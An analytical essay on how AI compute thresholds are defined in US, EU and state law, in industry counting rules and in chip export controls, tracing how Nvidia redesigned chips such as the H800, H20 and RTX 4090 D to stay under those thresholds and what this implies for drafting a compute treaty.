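The order used the same phrase for hardware, requiring reports on clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second. Including integer operations matters here even if nobody trains in integers, because the A100 is twice as fast in INT8 as in FP16. Half as many A100s therefore reach the threshold as would under a floating-point definition.

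The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 used an even wider term, "computational operations", and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. The state has since amended the act, which applies from January 2027, to bring it closer to California's law. An INT8 run counts under either the original New York wording or California's.

California also considered a test that would have made the number format nearly irrelevant. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), a May 2024 version of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Models would have been judged by benchmarks, so one trained in integers or with a better algorithm would still have been covered if it performed well enough. But a developer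 couldn't be certain before training whether its model would be covered. The final version of the bill returned to a fixed number of operations and added a minimum training cost of more than $100 million.

### The European definition

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 3 defines such an operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes these numbers as integers of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base.

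The definition doesn't specify a bit length, so it covers every floating-point format from FP64 to FP4 and counts each operation as one. It also includes "assignment", which ordinarily means storing a value. A literal count would therefore include copying numbers as well as calculating with them, and nobody measures training runs that way.

Whether the AI Act counts integer operations is harder to settle. Its definition of a floating-point operation follows the one in Executive Order 14110 almost word for word. That definition caused no problem in the order, whose threshold counted "integer or floating-point operations", but the AI Act's threshold leaves out "integer or". A company's lawyer could argue that the European legislators knew the American phrase and chose a narrower one. On that reading, the INT8 run with one per cent of its operations in floating point would not reach the EU threshold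 until it had used 10²⁷ operations in total. The EU's limit would then be ten times looser than California's for this run, although it is normally ten times stricter.

| Text | What it counts | Threshold | Where the INT8 run reaches it, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 32-bit floating-point operations | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶, if the remaining one per cent is in FP32 |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Integer or floating-point operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
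| California's SB 53 | Integer or floating-point operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| EU AI Act | Floating-point operations of any length | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The Commission would have good arguments for counting integer operations. Article 51 refers to the "amount of computation" used in training, "measured in" floating-point operations. A training run that uses integer operations plainly involves an amount of computation, and one can read "measured in" as naming the unit, as a law might measure the energy of any fuel in kilowatt-hours. EU courts also interpret laws by their purpose, and the purpose here is to find powerful models.

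The Commission could also argue from Article 3's description of a floating-point number as an integer scaled by an exponent of a fixed base. INT8 numbers fit that description if the scale factor for their group is a power of two, but fit less well if the factor can be any number. On a close reading, a legal duty might therefore depend on how a programmer rounds scale factors, which would be strange.

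The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models narrow the gap in practice. They accept estimates of training computation based either on the hardware or on the model's architecture. In the usual architectural estimate, each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token, or fragment of text, that the model trains on:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

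A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes out at 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The formula has no term for the number format, so an INT8 run gets the same result as an FP16 one. The hardware method, which multiplies chips, time and speed, is less clear for INT8, because a company has to enter a speed and data sheets list INT8 rates in operations per second, not FLOP/s. The guidelines show how the Commission is likely to count, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of Article 3.

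The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without new legislation as algorithms and hardware improve, but it isn't clear that this power would let it rewrite the definition of an operation. Because 10²⁵ only creates a presumption, the Commission can also designate a model on the evidence of its capabilities. A provider that passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but one that believes its integer operations don't count would not do so, and the Commission would learn of the model later, some other way.

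Pistillo and Villalobos quote the American and European wordings in the introduction to their study of loopholes without comment on the difference. None of the four techniques they examine is a change of number format:

- Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, which they would count once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training.
- Model reuse, in which a developer trains a new model with the help of an old one. They put the saving at up to about tenfold.
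- Model expansion, which enlarges a trained model instead of starting again and saves 20 to 76 per cent.
- Heavier computation when the model is in use, which can make up for less training.

In the INT8 example, the count falls a hundredfold, far more than the estimated tenfold saving from model reuse. The tenfold estimate draws on experiments, though Pistillo and Villalobos caution that those experiments weren't designed to measure it. The hundredfold figure, by contrast, assumes that a developer can train a competitive model almost entirely in integers. The integer gap is also much easier to close. The American wording already closes it, whereas a rule on model reuse would require estimating how much one model derives from another.

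### The Frontier Model Forum's counting rules

The most explicit statement on number formats comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends counting every numerical operation equally, integer or floating-point, at any precision, on the grounds that the total number of operations mainly determines what a model can do. An INT8 run therefore counts in full, with no conversion factors to negotiate.

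Other rules in the same brief reduce the total, and the most important one excludes recomputation. Training adjusts a model's parameters using intermediate results from the forward pass, in which the model processes its examples. Storing all these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that these repeated operations only save memory and don't make the model more capable.

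Excluding repeated operations makes sense if the count is meant to track capability, but it can leave out a quarter of the chips' work. Of the six operations per parameter and token in the formula above, two belong to the forward pass and four to the backward pass, which calculates the adjustments. Repeating the whole forward pass adds another two, so the chips perform eight operations for every six that count.

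The brief also lets developers choose between two methods. One is a formula based on the model's architecture. The other multiplies the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed, which overstates the total. Take 2,500 H100s that train a model in FP16 for 100 days at half of peak speed and recompute every forward pass:

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Chip-days × peak speed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations the chips actually performed | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |
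| The same without recomputation | 0.80 × 10²⁵ |

The first and last figures both follow the recommendations, but they fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls the architectural method more precise and often preferable, but expects firms to use the hardware method for a first assessment. A company has a reason to recalculate if that assessment puts it above the threshold.

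An inspector would have trouble checking the lower figure from outside, because a hardware counter of the kind Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would count the repeated forward pass along with everything else. To subtract that pass, the inspector would need to see the training software or trust the developer's account of it.

Developers may also ignore parts of the calculation that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. This is ordinary rounding for a company checking whether it has passed 10²⁶, but 5 per cent of 10²⁶ is 5 × 10²⁴, five times the largest run that either Miotti or the MIRI draft would permit. The tolerance suits a reporting rule better than a ban, because under a ban somebody will eventually exceed the limit by 4 per cent and claim that the excess falls within the allowed approximation.

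The brief also excludes discarded versions of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include anything from them. The appendix to Aguirre's essay excludes them only when a human decided which versions to discard. If a program trains a hundred candidates and automatically keeps the best, the Frontier Model Forum's rule would count only that one, while Aguirre's arguably counts all hundred, since a different result in any of them could have changed which one was kept. Aguirre describes the Forum's guidelines as less precise than his proposal and as including less of the computation.

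When several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer has to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. It can identify the best one by public benchmarks, private benchmarks or its own overall evaluation. This reduces paperwork under a reporting law, where officials mainly want to know about the most capable system. A treaty that prohibits every run above a limit couldn't use this rule, because every variant over the limit would be illegal.

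## US chip export rules: a definition rewritten as chips were redesigned

No treaty limiting AI computing is in force, so nobody has yet had a reason to design a chip that falls just outside one. Nvidia has, however, designed chips to fall just outside US export rules. In October 2022, BIS began to define which AI chips need a licence for China. Nvidia then changed its products to stay outside the definition, and BIS changed the definition in response. The public record of each round shows what Nvidia was willing to give up, how much its buyers lost and how long BIS took to react.

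### Earlier units for computers

In the 1990s the US and its allies measured computers by Composite Theoretical Performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula gave shorter numbers less credit:

weight = 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96)

The rules measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), counting a 64-bit operation in full, a 16-bit one as half and an 8-bit one as five-twelfths. The thresholds quickly became outdated, and the US raised its limit for a group of countries that included China and Russia from 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002.

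In 2006 the US switched to Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT):

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. Operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits are not counted. This suited the supercomputers of the time, which needed many digits to simulate weather and nuclear weapons. The limit started at 0.75 WT and had reached 70 WT by the October 2023 BIS rule.

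AI chips score low on this scale. An H100 performs 66.9 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives 20 or 60 WT depending on the weight, so a single chip is under the limit either way. The H20, which Nvidia later made for China, performs about one trillion and scores less than 1 WT. It also performs 148 trillion FP16 operations per second, which this scale does not count but the older MTOPS formula would have counted at half weight.

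BIS still counts only 64-bit and 32-bit operations in its definition of a "supercomputer", which it uses to restrict sales for particular projects in China. A system qualifies if it can perform 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s are enough. A system built from chips that work only in 16 bits or fewer would not qualify, however many chips it had.

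### October 2022: two conditions joined by "and"

The first AI chip rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued on 7 October, multiplied speed by bit length so that short formats would count. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, came to 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, adding both directions and leaving out ordinary working memory.

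The rule gave 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits, as examples of meeting the first condition. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion in FP16, so it scores 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the threshold of 4,800. Its NVLink connections, which join the GPUs inside a server, carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second, the second threshold. BIS evidently chose both thresholds to cover the A100.

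The transfer condition made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must exchange results at every step, and a chip with slow links is less useful for that work. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by failing either one, and would naturally reduce whichever capability mattered less to the customer.

Nvidia announced the A800 about a month later and the H800 the following spring. In the number formats used for AI, both were as fast as the chip they replaced. Nvidia cut the links to 400 gigabytes per second. (On the H800 it also cut 64-bit arithmetic to about one trillion operations per second, but AI developers have little use for that.) The rule counted all inputs and outputs, so the figures below add the ordinary connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer:

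| Chip | Dense FP16 rate × 16 | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Covered in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,830 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,830 | 528 | No |

The H800 was legal to sell even though its score was more than three times that of the A100, which the rule restricted. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the fast links, so Nvidia could not comply by slowing the links with a software setting that a customer could reverse.

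The slower links reduced performance less than regulators assumed. Engineers can schedule much of the data transfer between chips to happen while the chips are computing, and a job that fits on one chip needs no such transfer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

### What the 2022 rule meant by an operation

The wording also had problems, which BIS learned about from the comments it requested. It received 43 responses and sorted them into 78 topics. One complaint, that "operation" was undefined, was well founded, as the rule's technical notes show.

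One note covered "primitive computational units", which included multiply-accumulate units. Under the note, a unit performed 2N − 1 operations for each output it produced from N inputs. A multiply-accumulate, A × B + C, has three inputs, so it counted as five operations, or as three if C, the running sum, was not considered an input. The industry counts it as two. The note did not apply to units whose work already counted as machine instructions, so it probably did not affect ordinary GPUs, but the maker of a less conventional chip could not tell which number to use.

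Bit length was just as uncertain. The 2022 note defined it as the length of the longest input or output of the operation. An A100 multiplies 8-bit integers but keeps their sum in 32 bits, so its INT8 score could be either 4,992 (624 × 8) or 19,968 (624 × 32). The rule's example pointed to the lower score, but its definition pointed to the higher one.

A third note listed "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations" among the operations that counted. A commenter thought this phrase might cover any kind of data processing, and so asked about routers and switches. The question was fair, because a large switch chip moves thousands of gigabytes per second, which easily met the transfer condition, and rewriting the address on a packet of data is bit manipulation.

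BIS settled the question about routers by stating what it had intended, which worked only because BIS both wrote and interpreted the rule. The new text resolved the question better, because TPP counts only multiply-accumulates and a switch chip does hardly any. TPP also takes the bit length from the inputs alone, which removed the doubt about INT8. BIS had considered publishing a practitioner's guide to the old calculation but decided to simplify the calculation instead.

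The agency also refused to exempt computers that contain a single covered chip, because exporters could otherwise avoid the rule by shipping chips inside computers. But it said that a DNA-sequencing machine is not a general-purpose computer, and that exporters should classify it without regard to the chip inside. An inspector who counts chips under a treaty could not accept that exception, because the machine's owner could still take the chip out.

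### October 2023: performance density

The 2023 revision dropped the transfer-rate condition for the main group of chips. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more was now covered, whatever its transfer rate, though chips not sold for data centres had an easier procedure. BIS told one commenter that the revised entry kept the condition, but the entry contains no transfer rate. The condition remains only in a lower tier of controls, aimed at countries such as Iran and North Korea.

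This was enough to bring the A800 and the H800 back under the controls. Both chips score above 4,800, so they would have been covered even without the rule's new density test. *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes*, a report by Export Compliance Daily, nevertheless attributes their coverage to that test, and an official made much the same connection.

Density dealt with a redesign that Nvidia had not yet tried. With a limit on each chip and no limit on the number of chips, a manufacturer can divide one large chip into several small ones. An official called these "chiplet workarounds". BIS therefore added a second measure:

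performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. An H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19.4. If a manufacturer cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800. The density would still be 19.4, because area and speed would both fall by the same factor, so the 2023 rule would cover the smaller chips.

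It uses four tests, and a chip is covered if it meets any of them:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The figure of 5.92 makes more sense when compared with the A100's density of 6.04. A chip with a density of 5.92 reaches a TPP of 4,800 at 811 square millimetres, close to the largest die that manufacturers can normally print in one piece. So paragraph a.2 applies the standard for a maximum-size chip to smaller chips.

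The "b" paragraphs cover what officials called grey-zone chips. A company could send these to China without a licence if it notified BIS and heard no objection within 25 days. It could not do that with a data-centre chip under paragraph "a".

Several kinds of chip remain outside all four tests. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is not covered at any density, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by cutting the H100 design into ten pieces instead of four. A buyer would then have to connect ten times as many parts, which takes more money and power, and BIS presumably judged that a sufficient deterrent. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is outside if its density is below 3.2, and one between 2,400 and 4,800 is outside if its density is below 1.6. BIS also excluded chips with a TPP under 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres.

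"Applicable" die area includes only logic dies, not memory, and only those made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Manufacturers adopted these transistors widely at about the 16-nanometre generation. Excluding planar dies stops a designer from lowering the density by adding a cheap die made with an older process beside the main processor. But a chip made entirely with planar transistors has no applicable area, so the formula divides by zero. BIS probably meant the density tests not to apply to such chips, which would leave only the limit of 4,800.

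### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China used the same die design as the H100, with most of its arithmetic disabled or slowed down. The H20 performs 148 trillion dense operations per second in FP16 and 296 trillion in FP8. Both give the same TPP:

148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

Running these figures through the rule gives four failures:

- For a.1 it would need a TPP of 4,800, about twice what it has.
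- It has enough TPP for a.2, but less than half the density.
- Its density is high enough for b.1, but its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400.
- For b.2 it would need a density of 3.2.

The H20 would have fallen under paragraph b.1 if it could perform another two trillion FP16 operations per second, an increase of 1.4 per cent. Such a small margin is hard to explain unless Nvidia designed the chip to stay just below the threshold.

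The density formula made this easier because it counts the area of the whole die, including circuits that the manufacturer has switched off. Disabling most of an H100's arithmetic circuits therefore makes it a low-density chip without changing the silicon. The manufacturer still pays for circuits nobody uses, but disabling them takes far less time than designing a new chip.

The specifications that Nvidia did not reduce matter more. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4.0 terabytes per second, against 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. It also has the full 900-gigabyte-per-second NVLink that the H800 lacked, because the new rule had dropped the condition on transfer rate. Within weeks of the new rule, Nvidia had found the quantities that the rule did not measure.

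Memory speed counts for so much because of the way a language model writes. It produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter from memory, while the arithmetic comes to only about two operations per parameter. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits, or 70 gigabytes. With one user, the limit is:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the model

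That gives 57 tokens per second on the H20 and 48 on the H100. The H20 is 19 per cent faster despite having 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, and it uses less than 3 per cent of its FP8 capacity.

The H20's advantage shrinks with many users, because a chip can read the parameters once and apply them to a whole batch of requests. By the same simple arithmetic, the H20 reaches its computing limit at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at about 295, so a busy service would get much more out of H100s. Real services fall between the single-user case and this estimate, since the chip must also read each request's stored conversation separately. Training depends mostly on computing speed, so matching one H100 takes nearly seven H20s.

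So the 2023 rule restricted what it measured, making training on newly exported chips more expensive while barely affecting the use of finished models. Whether that was a failure depends on the rule's purpose. BIS had written mainly about chips for training advanced models, but models that reason at length before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1, do much of their computing after training.

The MIRI draft would treat the H20 very differently than BIS does. A cluster needs 107 H20s to exceed 16 H100-equivalents of TPP, but only 14 to exceed 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Without the memory test that MIRI added in April 2026, an owner would not have had to declare a cluster of about a hundred H20s, even though it would be very well suited to running large models.

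### Memory limits, and a letter about one chip

BIS first controlled memory as a separate product in December 2024, when it restricted high-bandwidth memory based on each stack's bandwidth per square millimetre. The rule targeted Chinese manufacturers that needed these stacks for their own accelerators. It did not cover the H20, because that chip's memory is packaged with a processor.

In April 2025 the US government made the H20 subject to an export licence by writing to Nvidia, without publishing a new definition. Nvidia told its investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, and that the company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. The *Financial Times* reported that Intel had given its Chinese customers specific thresholds: 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input/output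 bandwidth, or 1,700 for the two together. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second.

These criteria are in some ways better than the published ones. A chip is covered if it passes any of the three limits, and the combined limit stops a designer from avoiding coverage by keeping a chip just under the other two. But only the companies that received a letter could be sure what it required.

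The restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from the licensed sales.

### The diffusion rule

A much larger change had failed in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. It was partly a response to reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Officials would decide on licences based on the destination, the recipient's security and the amount of computing power involved.

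This last factor turned TPP from a test for one chip into a quantity that officials could add up. The rule gave most countries an allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A country cannot stretch such an allowance by dividing a chip into smaller ones, provided the smaller chips are still covered. But the allowance kept the old gap, because it applied only to chips in paragraph "a" of the 2023 definition. A country could have bought any number of H20s without using any of its allowance.

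Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. No country's allowance took effect, so the episode provides no evidence of how well a quota in TPP would work.

A companion rule from the same week took a more promising approach to chips that have not been designed yet. It required chip factories to presume that an advanced-process chip was covered unless the designer was on an approved list or a trusted party showed otherwise, for example by confirming that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The factory does not have to rely on an unknown customer's claims about the chip's speed, and the customer would find it hard to misrepresent the transistor count because the factory makes the chip.

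### The terms of January 2026

The next published change loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It left the 2023 definition alone, so the same chips still needed a licence. What changed was the way officials decide on applications for China and Macau. They had presumed that the answer was no, and would now consider each application on its merits if the chip met two limits:

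- TPP below 21,000.
- Total DRAM bandwidth, the speed at which the chip reads its working memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the AI hardware installer Introl, lists the H200 at 15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the MI325X at 20,800 and 6,000. AMD's less rounded figure for processing speed gives the MI325X 20,918 TPP, which is 0.4 per cent below the limit. The agency fitted these thresholds to two existing chips, whereas in 2022 and 2023 designers had fitted their chips to the thresholds.

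The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had needed a special letter to restrict nine months earlier. No new finding about the chips explains so large a jump, although a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The government had changed its view of whether selling the chips to China was good for the United States, and it had also arranged to share in the proceeds. Loveless, in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, refers to a 25 per cent US cut.

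The 2026 text is still the most carefully drafted of the series. In 2022 a chip was unrestricted if it stayed under either limit, whereas the 2026 text gives lenient treatment only to chips that are under both.

The definition of bandwidth is also hard to get around by relabelling. It covers the stacked memory of data-centre chips and the type used on graphics cards, and any connection to DRAM not already counted as interconnect must count as memory. One gap remains, because the rule does not limit interconnect bandwidth, so memory that a chip reaches over the interconnect does not count toward the 6,500 limit. Applicants must report their interconnect bandwidth, so officials would at least see the figure. Memory built into the processor die is usually SRAM rather than DRAM, and does not count.

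Applicants must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. Under the 2022 and 2023 rules, the score came from the highest figure in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure.

The condition most relevant to redesign looks like a trade measure. For each product, the total TPP that a company sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped 100,000 H200s to US customers, it can send up to 50,000 to China and Macau. A chip made specially for China has no US customers, so its limit would be zero. Nvidia would gain little from designing another H20 for these terms, because it would first have to sell the weakened chip in the United States.

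The rule's summary limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the binding text has no such condition. If officials follow the binding text, a chip launched later in 2026 could qualify as long as it stayed under both limits and sold well enough in the United States.

### What carries over to a treaty

BIS needed performance density because it assessed each chip separately. A treaty that adds up all the chips in a cluster needs it less. Under the MIRI draft, ten chips that each have a tenth of an H100's TPP count as one H100-equivalent, and an H20 counts as 0.15. But a chip can be included in the sum only if the definition covers it, a condition the diffusion rule failed to meet. A treaty that set a minimum performance for individual chips would bring the problem back, because buyers would look for the best chip just under the minimum.

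Adding up TPP also doesn't limit quantities that TPP leaves out, such as memory and link speed. Nvidia reduced its chips' link speed when BIS measured arithmetic and links, then reduced arithmetic instead when BIS measured arithmetic and area. Under a cap on TPP, the owner of a small cluster will want as much memory and link speed as possible per point of TPP, and treaty drafters should expect manufacturers to meet that demand. They should therefore set separate limits on memory and links from the start, with a cluster covered if it exceeds any one of them. The drawback is that these limits would also cover more harmless hardware, such as database servers with a lot of fast memory.

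The public comment process is also worth copying. Within months, people whose job is classifying products had pointed out the undefined operation, the router problem and the difficulty of scoring reprogrammable chips. Negotiators could publish a treaty's technical annex for similar comment before anyone signs it.

A treaty will be harder to revise at this speed. BIS took a year to close the gap that Nvidia had found in about a month, and roughly another year and a half to restrict the H20. Conditions were favourable, since BIS is a single agency that can issue a final rule without prior notice and put it into effect on the day of publication. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had promised updates "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily.

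International control lists change more slowly. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which civilian goods with military uses to control. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), members approve changes by consensus at a yearly meeting, and each government then writes them into its own law. The United States did not publish the December 2017 changes until October 2018. BIS said in 2023 that it would propose its AI chip controls to the group, but Russia is a member and can block them.

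That document also records a mistake in the battery controls. In 2016 BIS raised the threshold in its main entry for rechargeable batteries from 300 to 350 watt-hours per kilogram, to match a Wassenaar change, but forgot to raise the ceiling of the lower tier, which still ended at 300. For two years, neither entry covered batteries between the two figures. The MIRI draft's definitions of advanced chips, AI chips and covered clusters also depend on one another, so an emergency change to one could leave a similar gap.

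BIS's ability to change its rules quickly also makes them hard to rely on. It restricted the H20 by letter in April, was preparing to license it in July, and by the following January was ready to consider much stronger chips. Companies and allies could only adapt. Under a treaty, a government that had given up its own chips would not accept another party's right to redefine the limit every few months, or to do so in letters that nobody else can read. A treaty also has many authors, so no single party could settle its meaning by explaining what was intended, as BIS did in its reply about routers. The annex has to state the intended meaning itself.

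Finally, the American rules dealt with Nvidia, a supplier that publishes its specifications, needs its home government's goodwill and wanted to comply. Its chips were legal, and anyone could calculate by what margin they met the limits. The export record is therefore good evidence of how an open, law-abiding manufacturer responds to a definition, but much weaker evidence of how a state-backed manufacturer that publishes no data sheets would respond. A treaty would have to measure that manufacturer's chips by testing them. The American rules also control where a chip goes but largely not who uses it. One commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that Chinese users could rent computers in other countries, and BIS replied that it was concerned and still considering what to do.

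## Consumer graphics cards

BIS aimed its October 2023 rule at data-centre chips, but the rule also covered the GeForce RTX 4090, Nvidia's gaming graphics card. The card has a TPP of 5,285, about 10 per cent above the threshold of 4,800.

Games and AI models use the same kind of arithmetic, so Nvidia builds its gaming cards and data-centre accelerators on the same basic designs, and sometimes on the same chip. The AD102 chip, for example, is in both the RTX 4090 gaming card and the L40S data-centre accelerator. A definition based on chip design would have to treat these two products alike, even though millions of people own gaming cards and few individuals own an L40S.

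### The RTX 4090 and 5090 beside the H100

The table compares Nvidia's top gaming cards of 2022 and 2025 with the H100, using Nvidia's own figures. Speeds are dense rates in trillions of operations per second.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 SXM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 330 | 419 | 989 |
| FP16 with a 32-bit running sum | 165 | 210 | 989 |
| FP8 | 661 | 838 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 5,285 | 6,704 | 15,830 |
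| Memory (GB) | 24 | 32 | 80 |
| Memory speed (TB/s) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.35 |
| Fastest link to other cards (GB/s, both directions) | 64 | 128 | 900 |
| Cards needed to exceed 253,440 TPP | 48 | 38 | 17 |
| Cards needed to exceed 1,280 GB | 54 | 41 | 17 |

An RTX 4090 has a third of the TPP of an H100, and an RTX 5090 has 42 per cent. Both ratios overstate how well the gaming cards train models. Developers normally keep the running sum in 32 bits during training so that rounding errors don't build up, and Nvidia halves the FP16 speed of its gaming cards when they work this way. The H100 and the L40S still run at full speed. Forty-eight RTX 4090s therefore have the same TPP as sixteen H100s but do the FP16 training work of about eight.

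Memory is a more serious limitation. A common rule of thumb allows 16 bytes per parameter during training, which covers the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's records. At that rate, an RTX 4090 has room for 1.5 billion parameters and an H100 for 5 billion. A larger model has to be split across several cards that constantly exchange data, which gaming cards do slowly. Nvidia dropped NVLink, its direct connection between cards, from its gaming range with the 4090, so the cards communicate through the PC's ordinary expansion slots.

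The remaining difference is legal. Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card drivers forbids using them in data centres, except for blockchain work. This restriction protects sales of the more expensive accelerators, but a treaty inspector could not enforce it.

The 4090 launched at $1,599 and the 5090 at $1,999. At those prices, exceeding the MIRI draft's cap with either card would cost about $76,000, compared with about $500,000 for sixteen H100s. The drafters cite the $500,000 figure as a sign that their cap will have little effect on hobbyists. That argument is weaker if gaming cards count, although shops have often charged far more than the launch price, and the $76,000 excludes the computers needed to run the cards.

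### A test based on what the maker sells the card for

BIS dealt with gaming cards by asking whether the manufacturer designs or markets them for data centres. If it does neither, and the TPP is under 4,800, the card needs no licence however high its performance density. At 4,800 or more, a gaming card is covered, but the exporter can use the 25-day notification procedure, which the Bureau of Industry and Security calls Notified Advanced Computing. Three products with the same AD102 chip therefore received three different treatments on their way to China:

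| Card | TPP | Sold for | Requirement under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 5,864 | Data centres | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | Games | Notification or licence |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,708 | Games | None |

News reports, including Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese factories disassemble Nvidia gaming GPUs to make AI accelerators*, described the RTX 4090 as banned, although the rule left the notification route open. Nvidia made a version that needed no permission, the RTX 4090 D, and released it at the end of 2023. It switched off 11 per cent of the processing cores, which put the card 2 per cent under the threshold. AI Business reports that this made the card only 5 per cent slower. The card's performance density is 7.7, so paragraph a.2 would have covered it if Nvidia had marketed it for data centres.

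The cuts to the RTX 5090 D, released in January 2025, were even less noticeable to gamers. It has the same number of cores and the same 32 gigabytes of memory as the ordinary 5090. Nvidia reduced only the speed of the matrix units, by 29 per cent, which gave the card a TPP of 4,750. A later version, the 5090 D V2, has 24 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second. That is 4 per cent below the limit of 1,400 that Intel reportedly told its Chinese customers about in April 2025. The first 5090 D was well above that limit, and Nvidia presumably designed the V2 to stay under it.

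The marketing test has become harder to apply to AI as a whole, because Nvidia now promotes gaming cards for AI too. It advertises them by their "AI TOPS", and in 2026 it introduced PAIR, a tool that sends parts of an AI agent's work to idle computers around the home. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia PAIR utility joins every GPU in your home into a cluster* (2026), PAIR works with gaming cards from the RTX 20 series (2018) onward. It runs finished models and doesn't train them. But a treaty that covered every chip "marketed for AI" would now include millions of cards in ordinary PCs, whereas BIS's wording, "for data centres", still leaves them out. The MIRI draft's phrase, "designed primarily for AI", is harder to apply than either, because Nvidia designs the 5090 mainly for games but the card is also very good at AI.

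A test based on how a chip is marketed would at least be clear for a company like Nvidia. It would work badly for a state-backed manufacturer, which could label almost any accelerator a gaming card as long as the device could also display graphics.

### Gaming cards in AI servers

Selling a card as a gaming product has done little to stop buyers in China from using it for AI. The *Financial Times* reported that factories there were taking gaming cards apart and moving their main components to new circuit boards for AI work. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*, the report relied on two factory managers and two chip buyers, who spoke of thousands of cards a month. One manager said he had been responsible for taking apart more than 4,000 cards in one December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000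 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. If all of them were RTX 4090s, they amounted to more than 1,300 H100-equivalents.

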